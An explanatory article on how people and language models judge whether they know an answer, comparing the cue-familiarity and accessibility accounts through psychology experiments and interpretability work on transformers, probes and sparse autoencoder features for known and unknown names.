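# Cue familiarity and retrieval accessibility in language models' knowledge of what they know

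## What are cue familiarity and retrieval accessibility?

Psychologists developed the ideas of cue familiarity and retrieval accessibility in the 1980s and 1990s to explain how people can judge that they know an answer without having produced it. People may base this judgment on how familiar the question looks (cue familiarity) or on how much comes to mind when they start to search for the answer (retrieval accessibility). Researchers now ask how large language models, the systems behind chatbots, make the same judgment, because a model that misjudges what it knows will either make up an answer or decline to answer a question it could have answered.

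When asked what instrument Elvis Presley played, most people feel sure they can answer before the word "guitar" comes to mind. If the question is about Dorvan Pellister, who does not exist, they feel equally sure they can't answer, without going through every musician they have ever heard of. A language model may likewise answer the first question and decline the second, or it may make up an answer, such as that Pellister played the cello. How could a person or a model tell, before answering, whether they know the answer?

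Psychologists call this the feeling of knowing, a judgment that one knows an answer or would recognise it, made before or without producing the answer. For a language model, the term describes only behaviour. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore call it a "functional" feeling of knowing, and they add that their experiments do not validate any theory of the human process.

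### Hart's procedure

The standard way to measure the feeling of knowing comes from *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience* (Hart, 1965). A person first tries to recall the answers to a series of questions. For each question they missed, they predict whether they would recognise the right answer on seeing it. They then take a multiple-choice test on those questions. *Accuracy of Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments for Predicting Perceptual Identification and Relearning* (Nelson, Gerler and Narens, 1984) gives the example of a question about the largest planet in the solar system, with Pluto, Venus, Earth and Jupiter as the options on the test. If people choose correctly more often where they predicted success than where they predicted failure, their judgments carry information about memory that their attempts at recall did not reveal.

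Hart ran two experiments, with 22 and 16 people, and concluded that the feeling was a relatively accurate indicator of what memory holds. Dozens of later experiments used the same procedure or a variant. According to Nelson and colleagues, they usually found accuracy reliably above chance but far from perfect. Some of the shortfall comes from the test. With four options, a person who knows nothing still guesses correctly a quarter of the time, and a person can also arrive at Jupiter by ruling out the other three. A correct choice after a "no" therefore doesn't always mean that the "no" was mistaken.

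Asher Koriat, a psychologist at the University of Haifa, had a more basic complaint about the procedure. In *How Do We Know That We Know?*, Koriat (1993) gives the example of a person who is asked to name the tiny principality between France and Spain. The experimenter moves on if the person says "Andorra", but counts "Liechtenstein" as a failure of recall and asks for a feeling-of-knowing judgment. What matters to the person, though, is whether any answer came to mind, and people do give higher judgments after wrong answers than after blanks. Asking for the judgment also reveals to the person that the answer was wrong. Koriat therefore collected the judgment on every question, whatever the person had recalled.

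Studies of language models can easily collect the confidence judgment before any attempt at recall. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Without Naming*, gave six models definitions and asked for the word that each one describes. For every item, they first asked the model how confident it was that it could pick the word out of four options. They then collected 21 attempts at naming the word and ran the four-option test, with each task in a fresh conversation. This design has all the parts of Hart's, but because the judgment comes first, an experimenter's verdict on the recall attempt can't influence it.

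### Three accounts of the judgment

Hart's own explanation was the direct-access account, in which the judgment detects the stored answer itself. A monitor in memory checks whether the answer is there, and the search begins only if it is. Koriat compares this to a computer that looks up a file name in a directory before opening the file. If the name is missing, the computer can report "file not found" without searching the disk. Such a monitor would benefit a fallible memory by preventing searches for things that were never there. Since monitoring and retrieval are separate processes in this account, a wrong name that comes to mind may derail retrieval, but the monitor should still register the right one.

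This account explains accurate judgments better than inaccurate ones. If people could inspect the memory store, their judgments should predict recognition very well, but the correlations in the literature are low to moderate.

The other two accounts drop the monitor and treat the judgment as an inference from clues. On the cue familiarity account, people judge whether they know the answer by how familiar the terms of the question are, without using the stored answer. Lynne Reder, Janet Metcalfe and their co-workers defended this view, mainly with experiments in which people were more likely to judge that they knew an answer after earlier exposure to the terms of the question, but not after earlier exposure to the answer. The account gives the right judgments for Presley and Pellister simply because one name is familiar and the other is not. It also predicts that people will wrongly say "yes"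 when a question contains a familiar name but asks for a detail they never learned.

On Koriat's accessibility account, the judgment depends on how much partial information comes to mind and how easily, whether or not that information is correct. As the person searches for the answer, they may retrieve fragments such as a first letter, the sound of a name, the place where they once read it, or things associated with the words of the question. They infer that they will recall the answer if many fragments come to mind easily, and that they won't if nothing does. Retrieval is the only process involved, and the judgment is a by-product of it. Koriat (1994) points out in *Memory's Knowledge of Its Own Knowledge* that when retrieval goes wrong, the judgment does too.

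Readers most often miss the clause "whether or not it is right". Koriat illustrates it with a day he spent at a conference trying to recall the author of a book on thinking. He was quite sure that the name contained a W and an N, less sure of an S, and remembered a Penguin paperback with a bluish cover. When a friend suggested Wason, Koriat saw at once that this was the wrong author, but that the letters had probably come from that name. After he put them aside, he remembered the right name, McKellar, which contains none of the three letters. He had felt strongly all day that he knew the answer, and he did. On the accessibility account, that feeling came from the parts of "Wason" he had recalled, even though it turned out to be valid. A defender of direct access would say it came from the stored name "McKellar".

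In this theory, correct and incorrect fragments raise the judgment equally until the person finds out that a fragment is wrong, so "partial retrieval" can include fragments that are not part of the correct answer. A related theory, target retrievability, ties the judgment to correct fragments only. Koriat regards this as circular, because a person would first have to know which fragments are correct, and a theory of the feeling of knowing is supposed to explain that ability. *The relationship between feelings-of-knowing and partial knowledge for general knowledge questions* (2016) describes earlier results as inconsistent on whether the accuracy of the fragments affects the judgment.

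Wrong fragments count as much as right ones, but Koriat argues that the judgments are still fairly accurate because most of what comes to mind is right. Suppose a person is asked 100 questions and says "yes" whenever any answer comes to mind and "no" otherwise. An answer comes to mind for 40 of the questions. If 36 of those answers are correct, 90% of the "yes" judgments are right, and the person seems to have good insight into their own memory. Now suppose the questions are chosen so that only 10 of the 40 answers are correct, using items like the capital of Australia, which makes people think of Sydney. The person follows the same rule and says "yes" just as often, but three-quarters of those judgments are wrong. The person has the same insight in both cases, and only the quality of the memory differs. Koriat adds a second, smaller source of accuracy, which is that correct fragments tend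 to come to mind faster than incorrect ones, so a judgment that gives weight to ease also indirectly gives some weight to correctness.

Cue familiarity and accessibility can work together. Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001), in *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics*, propose that familiarity acts early and that accessibility acts later, only when the question seemed familiar enough to set off a search.

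### Available and accessible memories

Koriat's theory can be confused with an older distinction between availability and accessibility. Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, call a memory available if it is in storage, and accessible if the person can retrieve it under the current conditions. Someone who fails to recall something may have lost the memory, or may only be unable to retrieve it then.

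To separate the two possibilities, they read lists of 12, 24 or 48 words to high-school students in the Toronto area. A category name came before each word or small group of words, for instance "crimes" before "treason, theft". Half of the students then wrote down the words they remembered on blank lines, while the other half had the category names printed on their answer sheets. Everyone had heard the same lists in the same way, so any difference had to arise during recall. The students who saw the category names recalled more words. The gap was widest for 48 words from 48 categories, where they recalled 19.8 more words on average, or 126% more. The students without the category names had evidently stored many words that they could not recall.

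Guessing from the category names does not explain the gain. Tulving and Pearlstone checked one of the lists where the cues helped least. Students with cues wrote down 3.1 more words each than students without them. If those extra words were guesses, only 0.16 of them should have matched the list by luck, but the students' actual advantage was more than ten times that.

In Tulving and Pearlstone's sense, an answer is "accessible" if the person can produce it. Koriat uses "accessibility" for everything that comes to mind during the search, much of which may have nothing to do with the answer. What comes to mind can therefore mislead people about whether they have the answer in memory. Someone who never learned that Canberra is the capital of Australia may immediately think of Sydney, Melbourne and the opera house, and Koriat's account then predicts a confident "yes" when they are asked whether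 they know the capital. Someone else may have stored a name that a single letter would bring back, but say "no" because the question evokes nothing. Xia and colleagues use Tulving and Pearlstone's distinction to ask whether a language model can hold a word that it fails to name, which is a separate question from what the model bases its judgment about its own knowledge on.

### How a transformer answers a factual question

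To carry the accounts over to a language model one needs some idea of what retrieval is in such a system. Nearly all current models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. In the notation of Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, simplified a little, the vector x of a token after layer ℓ is

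x(ℓ) = x(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

Here a is the contribution of the attention sublayer, which copies information from earlier tokens, and m is the contribution of the MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer, a small neural network that processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

A factual question has a subject (the entity it is about) and a relation (the attribute it asks for). In "What instrument did Elvis Presley play?", the subject is Elvis Presley and the relation is the instrument played. Geva and colleagues blocked parts of the model's computation, observed what failed, and found that the model combines the subject and relation in three steps.

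The first is enrichment, in which the MLP sublayers in the early layers add information about the subject to the vector at the last token of its name. Geva and colleagues decoded such vectors into words. For Joe Montana, the top words from one model's vector included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback"; for the pianist Ferruccio Busoni, they included "music", "piano" and "composition". In the later layers, close to half of the top 50 tokens were words associated with the subject on Wikipedia. Switching off the early MLP sublayers reduced this share by about 88%, while switching off attention reduced it by less than 30%.

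Next, attention carries the relation to the final position of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. Blocking this transfer cut the probability of the predicted answer by 35–45%.

In the third step, upper-layer attention at the final position reads the subject's vector and extracts the attribute that the relation calls for. Preventing the final position from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the answer's probability by up to 60%. In the larger of two analyses of where the answer emerges, which used GPT-2, an attention sublayer visibly moved the answer to the top rank in 68% of the questions. Before that, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average among the words decoded from the subject's vector.

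Early in the computation, the model has already assembled a lot of information about Presley, but the answer to the question is still far down the list. This matters for the theories because a judgment that drew on this stage could reflect that the name is well known, or that it brings up a lot of information, before the answer has emerged.

The three-step picture comes from Geva and colleagues, who studied only GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-J (2021), and only questions that the models answered correctly, so it does not cover a case like Dorvan Pellister. The roles of the sublayers also vary between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the role of early MLP sublayers in GPT-type models but finds that factual associations are more concentrated in attention in Qwen models. Fu and colleagues and Xia and colleagues both worked mostly on Qwen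 models.

### Activations, probes and AUROC

The vector that a model computes for a token at a given layer is called an activation, or hidden state. Anyone who runs a model on their own machine can record its activations and look for patterns in them, usually with a probe, a small classifier trained to read some property from the activations. To build a probe for self-knowledge, a researcher collects a few thousand questions, records an activation for each before the model answers, and notes whether the answer is right. The probe learns a weight for each number in the vector, so that the weighted sum is high for questions the model gets right and low for the others. The researcher then tests the probe on questions it was not trained on. If it works, the activations contain information about whether the model will answer correctly, though the model may not use that information.

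Researchers commonly score probes and other signals by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a signal ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a model answers five questions. The three it gets right had scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 beforehand, and the two it gets wrong had 0.6 and 0.2. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives six pairs. The right answer has the higher score in all but one (0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

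The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If every score in the example were half as large, the AUROC would still be 0.83. A signal can therefore rank questions well even when all its scores are far too high. In *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, Steyvers and Peters (2025) report that GPT-3.5's confidence on a multiple-choice test had an AUROC of 0.778, although the model was overconfident throughout.

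### Four ways to read a model's judgment

Experiments on models use four readouts of what a model "knows about what it knows".

The simplest measure is refusal, meaning whether the model answers or says that it does not know. Users see this behavior directly, but it is a coarse measure. It gives only a yes or no, which reflects both the model's judgment and any habit of declining it learned in training.

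A stated rating requires the model to give more detail. Xia and colleagues, for example, had their models generate, as text, a number from 0 to 100 for how likely they were to recognise a word.

The third readout is the probability of "yes". The researcher asks the model whether it can answer the question correctly and, without waiting for a reply, reads off how probable the model makes each of the two possible replies. Fu and colleagues turn these into an answerability score:

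J = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.30 and "no" a probability of 0.10, with the rest spread over other words, J is 0.75.

The fourth is a probe on the activations, which doesn't use the model's words. It measures what someone could learn about the model from its internal state, so its output is a judgment by the model only in a loose sense.

These readouts can disagree about the same question. Steyvers and Peters report that confidence measured from token probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones better than confidence stated in words, so a finding made with one readout may not hold for another. Research on hallucination, in which a model states falsehoods as fact, often uses two other signals: how much a model's answers vary over repeated attempts, and the probability it gives to "true" when shown its own answer. Both require the model to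 answer first, as Xia and colleagues point out, so they fall outside the feeling of knowing as defined here.

The direct-access account predicts that these readouts depend on whether the model has stored the particular answer, regardless of how famous the subject is. The cue familiarity account predicts that they depend on how well the model knows the terms of the question, so asking for the name of Presley's childhood dentist should produce nearly as firm a "yes" as asking for his instrument. The accessibility account predicts that they rise with the amount of material the model begins to retrieve, including false associations, so two equally familiar names could produce different judgments. Familiarity and partial retrieval are hard to tell apart inside a transformer mainly because names that appear often in training text usually have many facts attached to them as well.

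## How were the two accounts tested in people?

People usually know more about familiar things than about unfamiliar ones, so the cue familiarity account and the accessibility account explain equally well why someone quickly says they know the answer to a question about Elvis Presley. To tell the accounts apart, psychologists had to make a question more familiar without teaching anyone the answer, or change how much came to mind without changing the question's familiarity.

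### Familiar questions with unknown answers

Lynne Reder tried the first approach in 1987. Her participants judged the frequency of a series of words, some of which later appeared in general-knowledge questions. They then decided very quickly whether they could answer each question. Koriat and Levy-Sadot report that seeing the words earlier made people more likely to say they could answer, but no better at recalling or recognising the answers.

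Arithmetic gives the experimenter more control because few people already know the answer to 25 × 39. Reder and Ritter (1992), in *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, gave people such problems and asked them to choose at once whether to retrieve the answer or calculate it. A choice to retrieve counted as a feeling of knowing. People chose retrieval more often for problems they had met more often, but any of the theories could explain this, since both the numbers and the answer of a repeated problem are familiar. New problems made from parts of old ones were more useful. After working on 25 + 39, people were also more likely to choose retrieval for 25 + 46 and 25 × 39, even though they had never seen either problem and so had no stored answer for a monitor to detect.

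Two findings count against the possibility that the judgment came from retrieval. Someone who sees 25 × 39 might start to remember 64, the answer to the addition problem, and on the accessibility account a wrong answer raises the judgment as much as a right one. However, Reder found that people made the judgment faster than they could retrieve an answer. Schunn, Reder and colleagues (1997) later gave people too little time to work out the answers to some of the repeated problems. Repetition still raised people's judgments for these problems, even though they had no answers to remember.

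People make the arithmetic judgments before any serious search. Schwartz and Metcalfe (1992), in *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*, asked whether familiarity also matters after a search has failed. Their participants first rated the pleasantness of some words, and half of the cues in the later memory test came from that list. They then studied pairs of words, either reading the second word or generating it. Generating the second word improved recall but did not affect the feeling of knowing, which was stronger when participants had seen the cue beforehand. Seeing the cue beforehand had no effect on recall. These results are hard to reconcile with the direct-access account, which predicts that a better-stored answer should produce a stronger feeling of knowing.

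A third experiment, with general-knowledge questions, gave less clear results. This time Schwartz and Metcalfe exposed people to the cues or the answers after the first attempt at recall, and both kinds of exposure raised the judgment. They ran a fourth experiment to fix problems with the third. Koriat and Levy-Sadot write that, across the series, exposure to the answer "generally failed" to affect the judgment.

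Metcalfe, Schwartz and Joaquim (1993) then varied both memory for the answer and repetition of the cue in one design. Participants learned two lists of word pairs in turn and took a test on the second. In the usual notation, A is the cue in the first list and B is its answer. B′ is a word similar to B, and C and D are new words. The example words below illustrate the four conditions.

| Condition | First list | Second list | What carries over |
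|---|---|---|---|
| A-B, A-B | ticket–ocean | ticket–ocean | cue and answer |
| A-B, A-B′ | ticket–ocean | ticket–sea | cue and a similar answer |
| A-B, A-D | ticket–ocean | ticket–hammer | cue only |
| A-B, C-D | ticket–ocean | violin–hammer | nothing |

Studying the same pair twice should help memory, and a similar answer should help somewhat. With ticket–hammer, the old answer "ocean" may interfere, so memory should be no better than for violin–hammer and could well be worse. If people could detect the stored answer, their judgments should follow this order. On the cue familiarity account, judgments should be high in the first three conditions, where people have seen "ticket" before, and low in the fourth. Metcalfe and colleagues found that a repeated cue raised people's judgments after they failed to recall the answer, while a repeated answer did not.

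Koriat accepted these results but argued that they count against direct access and target retrievability (the theory that only correct fragments raise the judgment), not against his own theory. His theory allows incorrect fragments to count too, so "ticket" could raise the judgment by bringing "ocean" to mind. In one of Metcalfe and colleagues' experiments, familiar cues did lead people to produce more answers, both correct and incorrect. The results of Brown and Bradley (1985) also fit both accounts. People felt surer that they would recognise the capital of a US state after seeing the names of other cities in that state. Those names could have made the state more familiar or supplied more candidates for its capital.

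### Right and wrong letters

To test the accessibility account directly, an experimenter has to count everything that comes to people's minds, including mistakes. Koriat did this with meaningless letter strings. In each trial of his first experiment, people studied a four-letter string, such as BKRN, and then did another task. They wrote down as many of the letters as they could remember, judged how likely they were to recognise the string among others, and then took the recognition test.

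The judgment rose with both the number of correct letters and the number of incorrect letters people wrote down. Recognition, however, improved with each correct letter and got worse with each incorrect one. Someone who remembered B, K and a mistaken T would therefore feel more confident than someone who remembered only B and K, but would be less likely to recognise the string.

Cue familiarity has trouble explaining this, because the request to recall the string was the same every time, so the cue was no more familiar on some trials than on others. The direct-access account could explain the effect of the correct letters, since people who remember more of them probably have a better record of the string. But it can't easily explain why incorrect letters, which go with worse recognition, should raise the judgment. Koriat could not control how many letters each person remembered, so the link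 between letters and judgments is a correlation, although it is in the direction that only his theory predicts.

The judgments also showed no sign of hidden knowledge. If people could inspect the stored string, their judgments should predict recognition better than a count of the letters they wrote down, right or wrong. Koriat (1998), in *Illusions of Knowing*, compares the two predictors. The judgments had an average correlation of 0.55 with recognition, and the letter count had a correlation of 0.58. In a second experiment, the figures were 0.47 and 0.56.

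That second experiment also measured how long people took to begin writing. When they started sooner, they gave higher judgments, even when the number of letters was the same. This supports the other half of the theory, that ease of retrieval matters as well as quantity.

### Illusions of knowing

Koriat argued that a judgment that ignores correctness can still predict recognition because most of what comes to mind is right. The letter experiment also supports this explanation, since 90% of the letters people wrote down were correct.

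This explanation predicts that the judgment will stop working when most of what comes to mind is wrong. In *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing*, Koriat (1995) tested this with general-knowledge questions, many of which he chose because they mislead people. He measured each question's accessibility, the share of people who gave any answer, and its output accuracy, the share of those answers that were correct. If 60 people out of 100 answer a question correctly and 15 answer it wrongly, its accessibility is 75% and its output accuracy is 80%. The 25 people who gave no answer should still feel that they know it, and most of the clues behind that feeling should be sound. If 15 people answer correctly and 60 wrongly, accessibility is still 75% but output accuracy is only 20%. The other 25 should then feel just as confident, even though far fewer of their clues are sound.

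People who could not answer a question gave higher judgments when many other participants had answered it, including for the misleading questions. Koriat takes the number of answers as a sign of how many clues come to mind when recall fails, and he confirmed in a separate experiment that more clues come to mind for questions that many people answer.

The feeling of knowing was a useful guide to recognition only for questions that drew mostly correct answers. For those questions, the judgments had a correlation of 0.50 with recognition in one experiment and 0.31 in another. For misleading questions, which drew mostly wrong answers, the correlations were −0.05 and −0.18, so in the second experiment people were less likely to recognise the answer the more strongly they felt they knew it. For the misleading questions that evoked the strongest feelings of knowing, people put their chance of choosing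 the right answer from four options at about 90% on average, but they chose it only about 35% of the time.

Some of these illusions may arise because people have learned the wrong fact. For example, everyone who wrongly answered a question about the capital of Uganda said Entebbe instead of Kampala. But most of the misleading questions got several different wrong answers, and about half got four or more, so people seem to have had various related material in mind that they couldn't dismiss. Koriat thinks they fail to discount it because they can't tell where a fragment comes from until they know the answer, as happened to him with the letters from "Wason".

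In an earlier study, Koriat and Lieblich (1977) gave 56 people 62 definitions and asked for the word that fitted each one. The definitions differed in how well they brought out the right word and, independently, in how strong a feeling of knowing they first evoked. This feeling was stronger for definitions that repeated information and for those that several other words nearly fitted. Both kinds bring more to mind without making the right word easier to find.

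Familiarity could still explain some of these illusions. When Koriat asked Israeli students which US state Yale University is in, none answered correctly, but 42% gave a wrong answer, naming nine different states. Those who gave no answer thought they had a 45% chance of recognising the right one, but only 8% did. Another group was asked which state is home to the College of William and Mary, and nobody offered an answer or felt they knew it. Both questions had the same 50 possible answers, so the students must have begun to consider candidates only for Yale. But they had also heard of Yale, so it was hard to say whether the name or the candidates produced the feeling of knowing.

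### Familiarity and accessibility in one experiment

Koriat and Levy-Sadot built their combined model around this example. In their model, people search only when the subject of a question is familiar enough. Familiarity should therefore always matter, but accessibility should matter mainly for familiar subjects.

To test this, the researchers wrote questions in sets of four. One set asked who composed and who choreographed *Swan Lake*, and the same about a much less famous ballet, *The Legend of Joseph*. Most people can name more composers than choreographers, so a question about a composer should bring more candidates to mind. To check the materials, separate groups of students rated how familiar the subjects were and named members of each category. The familiar subjects averaged 8.99 out of 10 and the unfamiliar ones 2.75. In 40 seconds, students named about seven members of the larger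 categories and two of the smaller ones.

Forty other students tried to answer each question, then judged their chance of picking the right answer from four options, on a scale from 25% (a guess) to 100%. The average judgment was 49.2% for familiar subjects and 33.0% for unfamiliar ones, and 44.6% for large categories and 37.6% for small ones. Koriat and Levy-Sadot plot the averages for the four kinds of question without giving the numbers, but these can be estimated from the averages above and the test statistics.

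| | Small category, such as choreographers | Large category, such as composers |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar subject, such as *Swan Lake* | 43 | 55 |
| Unfamiliar subject, such as *The Legend of Joseph* | 32 | 34 |

A larger category added about 12 points when the subject was familiar but only about 2 when it was not. The direction of the effect is also surprising, because more candidates should make the right one harder to find. Someone who reasoned carefully about their chances would therefore be less confident about the composer than about the choreographer.

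People also recalled more correct answers to the questions with higher judgments, so direct access could also explain the judgments. Koriat and Levy-Sadot therefore repeated the analysis with only the eight sets in which nobody had recalled a correct answer, and found the same pattern. Recognition does not explain the pattern either, because people scored 27.6% overall on the recognition test, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. When the subject was unfamiliar, they did worse on the large categories (20.8%) than on the small ones (32.4%), although their judgments were slightly higher for the large ones.

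The interaction may be an artifact of the scale, because judgments for unfamiliar subjects were already close to its lower limit of 25, which left less room for a small category to lower them. The next experiment avoided this problem by asking for a "yes" or "no". Sixty students decided whether each question should count towards their score on a later two-option test, where a right answer would earn a point and a wrong one would lose a point. Half had to decide as soon as they had read the question, and took 2.2 seconds on average. The other half had to think for 10 seconds first.

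| Percentage of "yes" decisions | Familiar subject | Unfamiliar subject | Large category | Small category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate decision | 60.3 | 21.9 | 47.6 | 34.6 |
| Decision after 10 seconds | 69.5 | 27.9 | 57.0 | 40.4 |

After the delay, category size again mattered more for familiar subjects than for unfamiliar ones. This interaction was not significant in the immediate group, which fits the idea that familiarity takes time to start a search. But the interaction did not differ significantly between the two groups, so the evidence that it takes time to develop is weak.

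Category size raised the immediate group's "yes" rate by 13 points, which the model did not predict. If accessibility matters only after a search, category size should have had little effect on people who answered at once. Perhaps 2.2 seconds was long enough for a short search. At Reder's suggestion, Koriat and Levy-Sadot pushed 20 more students to answer even faster, in 1.7 seconds on average. The effect of category size remained but shrank to about 8 points (55.4% against 47.6%).

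They responded by dividing accessibility into two parts. Some associations come to mind automatically while a person reads the question, and these affect even a fast judgment about an unfamiliar subject. Others come to mind only through a deliberate search, which starts only if the subject is familiar. This revision is reasonable, but they made it after seeing the results, and it means that part of accessibility acts in the same early period as familiarity.

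Response times give some independent support for two processes. In the first immediate group, people said "yes" faster when the subject was familiar (2.14 seconds against 2.39), but familiarity, if anything, slowed "no" answers. Large categories tended to slow both answers, and clearly slowed "no" (2.30 seconds against 2.11). If familiarity and accessibility were the same thing, they should have affected response times in the same way.

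### Familiarity and "don't know"

People risk nothing by giving a high rating, but they may be wrong if they answer a question instead of saying "don't know." Glucksberg and McCloskey (1981) and Klin and colleagues (1997) made questions more familiar to people who did not know the answers. Those people became slower to say "don't know" and more likely to claim wrongly that they knew.

*Cue familiarity and 'don't know' responding in episodic memory tasks* (Hanczakowski, Pasek and colleagues, 2013) reports seven experiments on this decision. In the first three, 96 students rated the pleasantness of 180 words, 30 of which were cues in the later test. They then studied pairs of unrelated words for two and a half seconds each. At the test, they saw a cue and tried to recall its partner. They then saw three words from the study list and could choose the partner or say "don't know". The experimenters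 discouraged guessing.

In the first experiment, the average feeling of knowing was 50.8% for cues from the rating task and 43.0% for the others. Across the three experiments, students also said "don't know" less often on recognition trials with familiar cues (29%) than on those with unfamiliar ones (34%).

Students might have said "don't know" less often because they remembered more. To check this, Hanczakowski and colleagues removed the "don't know" option in the third experiment and made everyone choose a word. Students chose correctly 69% of the time with familiar cues and 68% with unfamiliar ones, so the familiar cue made them more willing to answer without making them better at recognising the word. The same check in the fourth experiment gave 58% and 55%, which was not a significant difference.

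The fourth experiment also asked students how confident they were in each choice. Their confidence averaged 60.3% for familiar cues and 55.4% for unfamiliar ones, but the level of confidence at which they were willing to answer did not differ significantly. Familiar cues apparently made students more confident in their answers rather than more willing to guess.

In Koriat and Levy-Sadot's model, a familiar cue might have this effect only indirectly, by encouraging people to search their memories and so bring more to mind. The fifth experiment therefore left out the recall attempt for half of the pairs. Familiar cues reduced "don't know" answers by a similar amount either way, from 37% to 30% without a recall attempt and from 33% to 28% with one. So the effect doesn't depend on an explicit attempt to recall the word, although students could still have searched their memories while they looked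 at the three options. In the last experiment, the cue did not appear at the test, and its earlier familiarity made no significant difference.

The effects are small, about five percentage points in most comparisons, and memory was somewhat affected too. In Hanczakowski and colleagues' first three experiments combined, students recalled slightly more words for familiar cues (18% against 16%), and in the fourth they recalled almost twice as many (11% against 6%). They also searched longer before giving up on familiar cues (4.2 seconds against 3.7). Besides seeming more familiar, these cues may therefore have brought a little more to mind.

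### Familiar surroundings

If a familiar cue can mislead people, a familiar background might too, even though it is unrelated to whether they know the answer. In *Metamemory in a Familiar Place* (2016), Hanczakowski, Zawadzka and colleagues showed 42 students pairs of words printed over photographs of landscapes, buildings and animals. At the test, each cue appeared over its original photograph, a photograph from another pair or a new one. When students failed to recall the answer, they judged how likely they were to recognise it. Their average judgment was 38.7% with the original photograph, 35.4% with one from another pair and 30.5% with a new one.

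Familiarity and accessibility could explain the higher judgments in the middle figure equally well. A photograph from another pair is familiar and gives no help with the answer, but it can bring back a wrong one. Students gave a wrong word on 31% of trials with those photographs and on 18% of trials with new ones.

In a second experiment, with 52 students, Hanczakowski and colleagues added photographs that students had only rated for pleasantness, before they studied any words. These photographs had not been paired with a word, so they could not bring a wrong answer to mind. The average judgment was still 45.0% with these photographs, against 36.3% with new ones, and students searched for longer before they gave up (5.9 seconds against 5.3). They recognised the missing words about equally often in both conditions (40% and 39%), and their judgments predicted which words they would recognise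 no better with the familiar photographs than with the new ones.

This is good evidence that familiarity can raise the judgment without any partial retrieval of an answer. Hanczakowski and colleagues nevertheless interpret it as an extension of Koriat's theory. They propose that people respond to everything that comes to mind at the time about the answer, the question or the background, without checking whether it is useful. A sense of familiarity would count as one of these things.

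### Continuing disputes

Psychologists still disagree about whether there are two mechanisms or one. Koriat and Levy-Sadot argue for two but concede that the concepts overlap. A name may feel familiar because information about it comes to mind easily, or unfamiliar because nothing does. Showing people a cue beforehand, the standard way to make it familiar, probably also increases the number of associations it evokes. If so, many experiments that support cue familiarity changed accessibility too.

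It is also unclear how cue familiarity and accessibility combine. In a study by Schwartz and Smith (1997), people learned different amounts of information about imaginary animals and then tried to recall the animals' names. They more often felt that a name was on the tip of their tongue if they had learned more about the animal, but only pictures had this effect, not facts about its diet and size. The extra information increased this feeling only when the cue was unfamiliar. Koriat and Levy-Sadot found the opposite, and they describe the reasons for the difference as unclear.

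Findings also differ on how the number of possible answers affects people's judgments. Schreiber and Nelson (1998) found that people gave lower judgments when a cue had more associated words, as if the words competed with one another. One proposed explanation for the difference is that only one word could be correct in such experiments, whereas several letters could be correct in Koriat's strings. Koriat and Levy-Sadot point out that this can't fully explain the difference, because their own questions also had only one correct answer and larger categories still raised the judgment.

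They suggest that a simpler change might separate familiarity from automatic associations. Whittlesea and colleagues (1990) found that people were more likely to think they had seen a word before when it was visually clearer. A clearer word is easier to read and so may feel more familiar, but there is little reason to expect it to bring more information to mind.

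## Does a model recognise familiar names, and does that decide whether it answers?

Researchers can test whether familiarity affects a language model's decision to answer by finding a sign of familiarity in its activations and changing it. Psychologists can make a question more familiar to people only indirectly, for instance by showing them some of its words beforehand. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found separate internal signals for familiar and unfamiliar names in small open models. By strengthening these signals, they could make a model decline a question about a famous person or invent an answer about someone who doesn't exist. This is the main mechanistic evidence for the cue familiarity account in models, although later tests cast doubt on how much models rely on these particular signals in ordinary use.

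### Sparse autoencoder features

A single number in an activation rarely means anything on its own. A model has more concepts to represent than numbers to represent them with, so it spreads each concept over many numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to undo this mixing. It converts an activation x into a much longer list of values, almost all of them zero, and then rebuilds x from the list:

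x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ + b

Each d is a fixed direction in activation space, each a is the strength of that direction in this activation, and b is a constant vector. During training, the network's score improves when the copy of x is accurate and worsens with every a that isn't zero, so the network has to describe each activation with only a few directions. Researchers call these directions features, and many of them match something a person can name. The activation at "Presley", for example, might be a sum of features for musicians, American men and the 1950s, plus a few that nobody can interpret.

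Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder learns from ordinary text without labels. If one of its features is active mainly on names that the model knows, the model probably already made that distinction. But an autoencoder has thousands of features, and a few might separate any two groups of names by chance, so researchers need to test their chosen feature on new names.

Features also make steering simple. To strengthen a feature, the researcher adds a multiple of its direction to the activation while the model runs:

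x(new) = x + αd

### Known and unknown names in Gemma

Ferrando and colleagues worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model for which sparse autoencoders were already available at every layer. They took 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts, along with a few attributes of each, such as a film's director or a player's birthplace. They had the model complete sentences like "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". An entity counted as known if the model got at least two attributes right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They discarded the rest.

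Next, they recorded the activations at the last token of each name, where earlier studies, including Geva and colleagues', had found that the model gathers information about the subject. For each feature they calculated a separation score:

s = share of known names on which the feature is active − share of unknown names on which it is active

A feature that is active on 80% of known names and 10% of unknown ones scores 0.7, the difference between the two. Reversing the subtraction picked out features for unknown names. The best scores rose through the early layers, peaked around layer 9 of 26 and then levelled off.

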